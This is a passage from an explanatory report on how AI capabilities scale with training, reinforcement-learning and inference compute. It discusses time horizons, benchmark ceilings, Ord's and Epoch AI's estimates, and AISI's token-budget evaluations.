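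Long tasks therefore reveal improvements that short tests miss, but using them as the measure does not reduce the compute those improvements require. When errors are rare, doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate per step. If lower pre-training loss were the only way to do that, each doubling would take about 90 times the compute, or 2.8 years if compute grew fivefold a year. Horizons have actually doubled within months, so either the assumption that steps fail independently is badly wrong, or much of the growth comes from something other than lower pre-training loss.

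Fogelson and colleagues plotted one METR trend in two ways to show how the choice of scale affects the gap between developers. They compared the frontier with a hypothetical developer that starts level with GPT-4 and follows the same trend more slowly. The gap keeps growing when measured in task length, but it grows for a while and then closes when measured as the chance of success on tasks of four minutes, one hour or four hours. They describe the curves as stylized estimates, not forecasts.

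### Two accounting examples

Dividing the growth of a measure by the growth of compute shows how much the measure grew for a given growth in compute. The table assumes training compute grows fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months. The two doubling times come from METR's work, which found a long-run trend of doubling every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

| Measure | Growth in a year | Growth per tenfold compute | Elasticity |
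|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 14 to 15 points | 20 to 21 points | not meaningful |
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | 8 times | about 20 times | about 1.3 |
| Time horizon, doubling every seven months | 3.3 times | about 5.5 times | about 0.74 |

Elasticity is the percentage change in an outcome for a one per cent change in compute. The horizon's elasticity is the logarithm of its yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of five. The ECI has no meaningful elasticity because its zero point is arbitrary, and percentage changes depend on where Epoch put that point.

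On the ECI, these figures look like ordinary logarithmic returns. On the time horizon, the answer depends on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows faster than compute, so the training compute per minute of horizon falls by more than a third each year. If it doubles every seven months, that figure rises by about half each year.

Both calculations include gains from other changes that happened as compute grew, such as better algorithms, better data and longer reasoning at each use, so they don't isolate the effect of compute. For a cleaner comparison, Ho and colleagues looked at models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training recipe. In three families of Meta's Llama models, their average result converts to roughly 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the figure in the table. The families differed considerably, and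 all of them were well behind today's frontier.

The compute figure is uncertain too. Developers have not published the training compute of the closed models that set the records in 2026, so the fivefold growth figure assumes that a trend estimated from earlier models still holds. If compute grew only threefold in the past year, a gain of 14 ECI points would work out to 29 points per tenfold increase in compute.

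Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to take the combined figure seriously anyway. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the two are not separate causes. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, they derive that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. If compute growth slowed, horizon growth would slow by the same proportion. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they find that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

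This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, which Whitfill and colleagues say have limited experimental support. Two quantities that each grow at a constant rate will always appear proportional, whether or not one causes the other. The possible acceleration in 2024 also fits poorly with strict proportionality. If horizons began to double every four months instead of every seven while compute kept growing at about the same rate, something other than compute growth must have changed.

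### Tests with a maximum

When a test has a maximum score, that limit can produce diminishing returns even if the models' underlying progress has not slowed. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, is a clear example. He plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against training compute, and concluded that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points. He treats a score of 90% as a proxy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason as people do, and argues that scale alone will not lead to AGI.

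Shukla's curve is a sigmoid that passes through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25 FLOP, and levels off near 95%. Two points cannot determine a sigmoid's position, steepness and upper limit, so the limit is largely an assumption. One of the points is also an estimate, because Anthropic has not published the compute used for Claude 4.1. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the 2022 fit 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is about 0.15.

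The headline figure is also one of several in the paper. Shukla puts the return at about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10^25 FLOP, about 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. The 12-point figure can only be the curve's slope at that point, because a model at 90% can gain only five more points before reaching the assumed limit, however much compute it uses.

The decline from 12 points to 3 to less than 1 is what we would expect as scores approach a limit. In Shukla's fit, each tenfold increase shrinks the return by a factor of 3.6, as happens when the remaining distance to the limit shrinks by the same factor. If the vertical axis showed the logarithm of that distance, the same curve would be a straight line, with no sign of diminishing returns.

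The ECI formula gives a second check. If a model scores 50% on ARC-AGI and gains 20 ECI points with every tenfold increase in compute, the first increase raises its score to about 98.5%. The second adds about 1.5 percentage points, the same return as in Shukla's headline, even though the model's ECI rises by another 20 points.

Almost all of the measured decline could therefore come from the test. This does not prove that the models kept improving at the same rate, because steady progress and a real slowdown can look the same when scores are near the maximum. Telling them apart requires a harder test. On the ECI, which includes harder tests, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 144 points and Claude Opus 5, released less than a year later, scores 162, according to Epoch AI. The limit that MMLU-Pro scores were approaching did not apply to performance across other benchmarks.

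A benchmark score can level off below 100% for reasons unrelated to the models. Ho and colleagues point out that some benchmarks contain many faulty questions, which cap the score that even a perfect model could reach. On a very hard benchmark, two models of quite different ability can both score zero, so years of improvement can go unmeasured before the score starts to climb. Scores on a single benchmark will therefore stagnate, rise rapidly and then stagnate again, even if the underlying ability has grown steadily.

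### Money as a measure

Revenue avoids some of these difficulties, because a dollar is worth the same at every level of capability and revenue has no maximum. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important" measure, since developers can keep multiplying their compute only if revenue keeps up. They also call for more research on how the two are related.

In a forum thread with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West quoted an OpenAI post with side-by-side charts showing the company's compute and revenue each tripling every year. OpenAI described a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract more users, and the resulting revenue pays for more compute. West read this as an argument that exponentially rising costs are acceptable because the resulting value also rises exponentially.

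If compute caused the revenue, the charts would imply an elasticity of almost exactly one. Ord accepted the numbers but thought this explanation implausible. He noted that loss falls with compute to the power of only about 0.05, and that revenue also depends on how useful people find extra intelligence and on what competitors offer. A company may also run out of new customers, and the industry has moved from a large one-time training cost towards a cost for every use. It would be a remarkable coincidence for the elasticity to stay close to one through all of these changes.

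His comparison with loss is the weaker part of this objection. A small exponent for loss does not rule out a large one for a measure that depends on loss, just as small gains in accuracy per step can multiply the length of task a model can complete. The coincidence is harder to dismiss, especially since the pattern covered only a few years.

Ord thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford than the reverse. Alternatively, the company might set its prices so that revenue keeps pace with what investors have put in. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. He was also unsure whether the compute chart included inference. If it did, part of the match would be unsurprising, because serving more customers takes more compute even when the model does not improve.

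West raised the separate problem of how to value longer tasks. If an AI's work is worth the wages it replaces, and hourly wages are constant, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, so value would grow in proportion to the time horizon. Value would then outpace fivefold growth in training compute if the horizon doubled every four months, but fall behind if it doubled every seven. West considered the assumption too simple and asked whether anyone had evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities, but Ord's reply did not supply any.

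Revenue can also exaggerate differences in capability. Fogelson and colleagues note that when a contract goes to whichever model performs best, a tiny lead can win the whole reward. A developer might then earn a large return on compute that improved its model only slightly. The industry would gain much less, because some of the winner's new income would be taken from its rivals.

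## Returns to training compute

Researchers derived the scaling laws for loss from experiments that varied compute and kept most other things the same. But a new flagship model usually differs from the last in its data, design and later training as well as its compute, so the returns to training compute are harder to measure at the frontier.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

According to Ord's *The Scaling Paradox*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 75 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 with about 67 times as much as GPT-3. Other accounts, including Ord's later essays, round each increase up to 100 times. Another hundredfold increase would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pre-train GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer.

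OpenAI first took a smaller step with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters of computers because no single cluster was large enough. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is about half of a 70-fold one. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

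GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

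OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that this would have taken more experiments, training problems and time than OpenAI could manage while competitors were catching up. The saving also applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected total spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

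According to Epoch AI, most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period, but these runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

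This weakens the argument's second premise, that recent gains came mainly from more compute, at least if "compute" means training compute. It also complicates the earlier estimate of ECI points gained per tenfold increase in compute, which assumed that compute grew fivefold each year. If the best models' training compute grew only threefold in two and a half years, or about 55% a year, the apparent gain per tenfold increase would be several times larger than that estimate. But much of it would be due to better post-training and longer reasoning.

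Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the gains available from post-training with little compute would soon run out. Outsiders cannot yet check this forecast because no compute figures have been published for the newest models.

### Comparing models of one period

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew 5,000-fold in about four years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, as in the Epoch estimate that Ord used, their effect over that period was equivalent to a further 80-fold increase in compute, approximately. Crediting the whole improvement to compute therefore overstates its effect. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 understates it, because GPT-5 is better but used less training compute, which makes additional compute look harmful.

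Models released at about the same time provide a fairer comparison. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta had little time to improve its methods between the first and the last. From the relation between their pre-training compute and their benchmark scores, tmychow predicts how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 matched or beat that prediction.

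On this evidence, GPT-4.5's modest improvement is what a tenfold increase in compute produces, not a sign that pre-training had stopped working. Methods that needed less compute could by then produce larger gains. But this test favors pre-training because it ignores progress in algorithms. GPT-4.5 came out nearly two years after GPT-4. If algorithms had improved threefold each year, the effect would have been the same as using about eight times more compute, and GPT-4.5 should have far exceeded a trend based on compute alone. A result close to the trend suggests that algorithms had improved less than this, or that the extra compute had a smaller effect than the Llama results implied.

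### Thousands of models on six benchmarks

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer could expect to reach with a given pre-training budget and the best available post-training. They compared models on a much larger scale, combining about 5,000 existing results from public leaderboards with their own tests of about 2,400 more open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

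For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should fall below. This boundary is a sigmoid function of the logarithm of compute. The fit penalizes the curve 49 times as heavily for falling below a model's score as for exceeding it by the same amount. This pushes the curve up towards the best models without letting a few outliers determine it.

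| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some drift |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Mostly stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Mostly stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning through long stories | 54% | Mostly stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Mostly stable |

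To see whether the boundaries moved, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, then tested the boundary fitted to each period on the next period's models. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but on MATH Level 5, too many later models scored above it. Mathematics scores therefore improved over time even at a fixed amount of pre-training compute, while most other scores depended more consistently on that compute.

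Small models show a similar contrast. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated score of the best models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models keep a clear advantage on tests of knowledge, while small models can now come close to the maximum on this mathematics test.

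However, a small model may still have used a lot of compute, because developers now train many small models on far more tokens than before. Among the newest models, the MATH boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end. Whether size had a larger effect on MATH Level 5 or MMLU-Pro also depends on the scale used. Late in the period, the same proportional increase in size added 0.76 to the log-odds of a correct answer on MATH Level 5 and 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. Because of where the scores started, these gains amounted to about 3 percentage points on MATH and 11 on MMLU-Pro.

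The researchers fitted the same kind of curve to scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, for closed frontier models whose compute is known. A more flexible curve gave a similar result. The method allows only curves that rise or stay level as compute increases, so neither curve could have shown scores falling.

Pre-training compute also leaves much unexplained. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the benchmark scores to three underlying factors that accounted for about 95% of the variation, only one rose clearly with compute. Using compute to predict the boundary for later models reduced the error by about a fifth compared with ignoring compute. Their compute figure covers only the base model's pre-training, so any gain from RL training raises the boundary without adding to measured compute.

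### Ord's reading of the o1 chart

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns to RL from the two-panel chart that OpenAI published with o1. One panel plots accuracy on AIME against RL training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. OpenAI left the compute axes unnumbered, but a later version of the chart adds relative values, which confirm that each axis covers a factor of about 100.

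Accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times more RL training. Each tenfold increase in RL training therefore adds about half as much accuracy, so going from 20% to 80% should take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more RL training.

Ord checks this against a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model. The chart covers the RL training of o1 and then o3. Over four tenfold increases in compute, accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. The table shows the results of applying his method to both charts, first assuming that the score rises in a straight line in percentage points, then in log-odds.

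| Chart | Gain per tenfold increase in RL | RL needed for 20% to 80%, in points | RL needed for 20% to 80%, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16.5 points | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o1 and o3 | 15.5 points | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

All four results roughly agree with Ord's rounded figure of 10,000, and changing the scale does not remove the difference between RL and inference. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the slope. At 20 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, the same gain would take 1,000 times the compute, and at 12 points it would take 100,000 times.

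Ord also compares models by the number of tokens they need. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits his rule that ten times more RL is worth about three times more inference. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on software engineering and science benchmarks. Ord notes that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but he infers that increase from the pattern, so the comparison is not independent evidence for the rule.

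### From 10,000 times to a million

Ord then asks how much more RL would produce an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. He calls the result an educated guess and reaches it in three steps:

1. One GPT generation took about 100 times more pre-training compute. This treats the whole improvement as a result of scaling, although methods improved at the same time.
2. Matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Ord takes this exchange rate from Andy Jones's 2021 study of board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Both came out before reasoning models, so he has to assume that the rate also applies to them.
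3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, which turns 1,000 into 1,000,000. This assumes that a ratio observed on a few benchmarks, over at most four tenfold increases in RL, still holds over six and for capability in general.

Together, these steps make the required RL multiple the cube of the pre-training multiple, so small changes to the assumptions have large effects. If a GPT step is 70-fold instead of 100-fold, the RL multiple falls from 1,000,000 to about 340,000. If the step stays at 100-fold but RL needs 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the RL multiple falls to about 32,000.

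Ord finds the high figure plausible because RL gives a model so little to learn from. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, but in RL it may write a long answer and learn only whether the result was correct. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. This helps explain why RL needs so much compute, but a constant disadvantage would only shift the line to the right on a logarithmic chart. It would not change the line's steepness, which the million-fold estimate depends on.

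In its account of GPT-5, Epoch AI claims that, with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. By Ord's rule, however, matching a tripling of pre-training compute would take 27 times as much RL compute. Epoch's estimate came from limited data and described a period when post-training was still a tiny part of the total, but the disagreement shows how uncertain the exchange rate between pre-training and post-training compute is.

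### What ten times more RL costs

Poor returns matter less while RL is a small part of the training bill. If RL compute is a fraction r of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
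| 10% | 1.10 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

On a logarithmic curve, each row of the table represents the same improvement. In the first row, the developer achieves it with 9% more training compute. Achieving it without more training would take about three times as many tokens every time someone uses the model. Once RL compute equals pre-training compute, the same improvement requires 5.5 times as much total training compute.

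Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his exchange rate, this would have given them the equivalent of one GPT generation. If RL now makes up half of the total, another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds to a million. For xAI's Grok 4, he calculated that this would mean replacing each of the company's 200,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) with five data centres as large as the one that trained the model, and using five years of the world's electricity production. He still thought that 10 or 100 times more RL could bring one or two more improvements.

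RL compute also grows more slowly once spending on RL matches spending on pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 with ten times as much RL training. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, which would add about 45 points on Ord's line if the test had enough room. Once RL makes up most of training spending, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch estimated was growing about fourfold a year. The gain would then be about nine points a year, even if each tenfold increase still added as many points as before. In 2025, Epoch thought this transition might happen within about a year.

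The timing depends on the share of compute that developers already use for RL, which few disclose. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch estimated the share for DeepSeek's main R1 model and models from Nvidia and Microsoft.

| Model | RL compute relative to pre-training | Basis |
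|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues, from 100,000 GPU-hours of RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | Ord's reading of an xAI chart |

The lowest figures probably do not represent frontier models. Before RL, Nvidia and Microsoft trained their models on worked solutions written by other reasoning models, so they benefited from RL that other companies had paid for. Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not reached equal spending but were probably close.

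Charts in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) showed success on training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy on unseen tasks also improved smoothly. Meta did not disclose how much compute each step used or how total RL compute compared with pre-training, so outsiders cannot tell how much a further tenfold increase in RL would add to Muse Spark's training compute. It would add about a third if RL's share were the same as R1-Zero's, but would multiply the total by 2.5 if RL had used 20% as much compute as pre-training. Meta also reported that its new pre-training methods matched its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, so pre-training had continued to improve while attention moved to RL.

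### Whether the slope is fixed

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the evidence was too limited to support the 10,000-fold figure. It said outsiders were reading slopes from a few points on charts without axis numbers, and that scaling trends often depend on details only the developer knows. The later version of the o1 chart partly resolves the axis problem, since Ord needs only relative compute, but it does not add data points or show how OpenAI trained the models.

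Epoch's more important objection is that better RL methods can make the line steeper. It cited experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which one combination of methods had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. By Ord's arithmetic, doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for a given gain. Going from 20% to 80% would then take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000, and a GPT-sized improvement would take 1,000 times more instead of a million. Epoch cautioned that the experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3, so the same improvement may not be available at the frontier.

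Epoch also doubted that the early models showed how well RL could work. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of training costs. Since then, developers have probably built better and more varied training tasks. They have also focused much of their work on subjects other than mathematics and coding, and a chart of AIME scores would not show progress in those subjects.

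Epoch agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL. But RL can also enable a model to do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference, and Epoch gives many of METR's tasks as examples. For those tasks, the gain from RL can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference.

Better pre-training can also raise the returns to RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports experiments on small language models that learned chess from records of human games, then practised on puzzles with RL. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. A one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

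For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on RL also rose with the budget, from 5% to 32%. The slope in OpenAI's chart therefore may not apply to RL on a better base model, and developers who increase both pretraining and RL could do better than Ord's estimate for RL alone. However, these models were tiny by frontier standards, and the interaction between pretraining and RL may be weaker at larger scales.

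### A straight line or a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested RL scaling with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The researchers set aside 1,000 of the problems and measured how often the model solved them as training continued. They described the results with a saturating curve of the same form as the sigmoid given earlier for loss:

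R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, R0 is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the amount of compute at which half the gain has been reached, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

They first compared different methods in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They checked the recipe's parts by removing one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of each run, and it closely predicted the second half. For their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 100,000.

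The fitted curves rise quickly and then flatten. ScaleRL's value of B was about 2, so going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes only nine times the compute, and going from 90% to 99% takes a further 3.3 times. OpenAI's models, by contrast, kept improving over four tenfold increases in RL compute. This may be because the OpenAI chart combines two models, and OpenAI may also have changed the training problems and methods along the way. Khatri and colleagues' curve describes one model trained on one set of problems with one recipe.

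The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about two percentage points. Allowing longer answers slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Other changes mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling, and some methods that performed best in short runs did not stay ahead in longer ones.

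This supports Epoch's view that the returns shown in an early chart need not last. It also gives a reason to doubt that a developer can keep improving a model by running the same RL process for longer. In these experiments, extra compute meant repeating the same problems, and the researchers had to change something else to get past the ceiling. The results come mostly from mathematics, and the main tests used problems similar to those in training. Khatri and colleagues left broader generalization and the effect of pre-training compute for future work.

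In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the saturating curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and coding. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the saturating curve both fitted almost perfectly. After that, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off, closer to the saturating curve. Predictions were fairly reliable for mathematics benchmarks but not for coding and planning. On a logarithmic scale, doubling compute covers less than a third of a tenfold increase, so even the successful predictions provide little evidence about Ord's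 extrapolation over six tenfold increases.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the measured benefit of RL depends on how many attempts a model gets. Most often, RL made the model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In those cases, RL made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. Extra inference could do the same if something could pick out the correct attempt. On BoxNet, however, a task the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The RL-trained model therefore solved problems that the base model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts.

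## Returns to inference compute

A model's parameters are fixed after training, but its scores can still rise if users give it more compute for each task. Whether the extra compute is worth buying depends on how quickly the returns diminish and on what a person would charge for the same task.

### How a fixed model turns compute into a higher score

A model can spend extra tokens in two ways. In serial scaling, it works longer on one attempt: it writes out more reasoning, runs programs, reads the error messages and corrects its mistakes. In parallel scaling, it makes several separate attempts, which differ because a model picks each token partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

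1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 44.

The chance of solving a single problem therefore rises quickly with repeated attempts. On a whole benchmark, the share of problems solved can look logarithmic in the number of attempts, because the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves a quarter of the problems 10% of the time, another quarter 1% of the time, a third quarter 0.1% of the time and the last quarter 0.01% of the time. Ten attempts at every problem will solve about 19% of them, 100 attempts 43% and 1,000 attempts 68%. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 percentage points because it makes another quarter of the problems likely to be solved.

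The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs to know which attempt is right. A programmer can run tests to find the version that works. Someone with ten different answers to a medical question may have no way to choose between them, in which case the extra attempts add little.

The cost of inference also behaves differently from the cost of training. If training costs T, the model handles N tasks over its lifetime and inference costs I per task, the average cost of a task is

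T / N + I

If a model costs $100 million to train and handles a billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each task. Doubling the training budget adds another 10 cents per task, or one cent if the model handles ten billion tasks. Raising inference spending from 5 cents to 50 cents per task adds 45 cents to each, however many tasks there are. Extra training is therefore often the cheaper way to improve a popular model, while extra inference suits a small number of valuable problems, because the user pays for it only on those problems.

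### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

The most detailed measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The paper also includes earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different set of models.

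Each model had ten runs at every task in the five main benchmarks. In half the runs, the system reported whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the text of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued.

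The table compares the budgets that evaluators typically use with the larger ones in this study. Budgets are in tokens per run, and the gains are averages across models.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget | Largest budget | Gain beyond typical budget | Curves at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Two oldest models flatten, later ones mostly still rise |
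| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Most flatten, but only after the typical budget |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six still rise |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | All six flatten within the typical budget |
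| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | All ten still rise |
| The Last Ones | A simulated 32-step cyberattack | – | 100 million | – | Three of five still rise |

For benchmarks with a range of typical budgets, the gain is measured from the top of the range, which explains why the software gains look so small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), a shorter account of the institute's work, reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of the benefit came before the budget reached the top of the typical range.

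"Flatten" also has a specific meaning here. McFadyen and colleagues call remaining growth weak if the last doubling of the budget added points at a rate below one per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points for the doubling. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs of each, two successes in the last doubling are enough to cross this threshold. On FrontierMath, where the researchers used only 12 tasks, one is enough. The classification shows where a curve was nearly level, but a curve just above the threshold may also have little left to gain.

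A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it could get no further, while Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the steps.

HealthBench results depended heavily on how runs were scored. Longer runs barely helped, but allowing more than one submission raised scores by about 14 points, nearly all of it within the first three submissions. The main scoring method credited each run with its best answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

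### What newer models gain from a larger budget

Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. To find out why, the researchers separated three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The largest gains were on FrontierMath and the hacking exercises, where newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The new models therefore gained more consistently by solving additional tasks than by solving the old ones more efficiently. Despite these average gains, AISI found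 that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

The token budget also affects estimates of time horizons. On AISI's hacking exercises, the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate is about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Twenty times the budget produces seven times the horizon, an elasticity of about 0.65. The token limit per hour of horizon nearly triples, so returns diminish, but fairly mildly. Across the past year's models, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a fixed low budget understates the rate of progress.

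Longer runs help some models more than others. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks that allow hours of gradual improvement. The average score rose from 38 to 45 as runs became 2.5 to 3 times longer. But the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. Some models had already made most of their gains, and others were stuck.

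This suggests that users can save money by deciding when to stop a run. Zheng and colleagues designed a rule that uses a run's progress so far and other models' records to predict its further gains. On recorded runs, the rule cut running time by about a third and lowered scores by only 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

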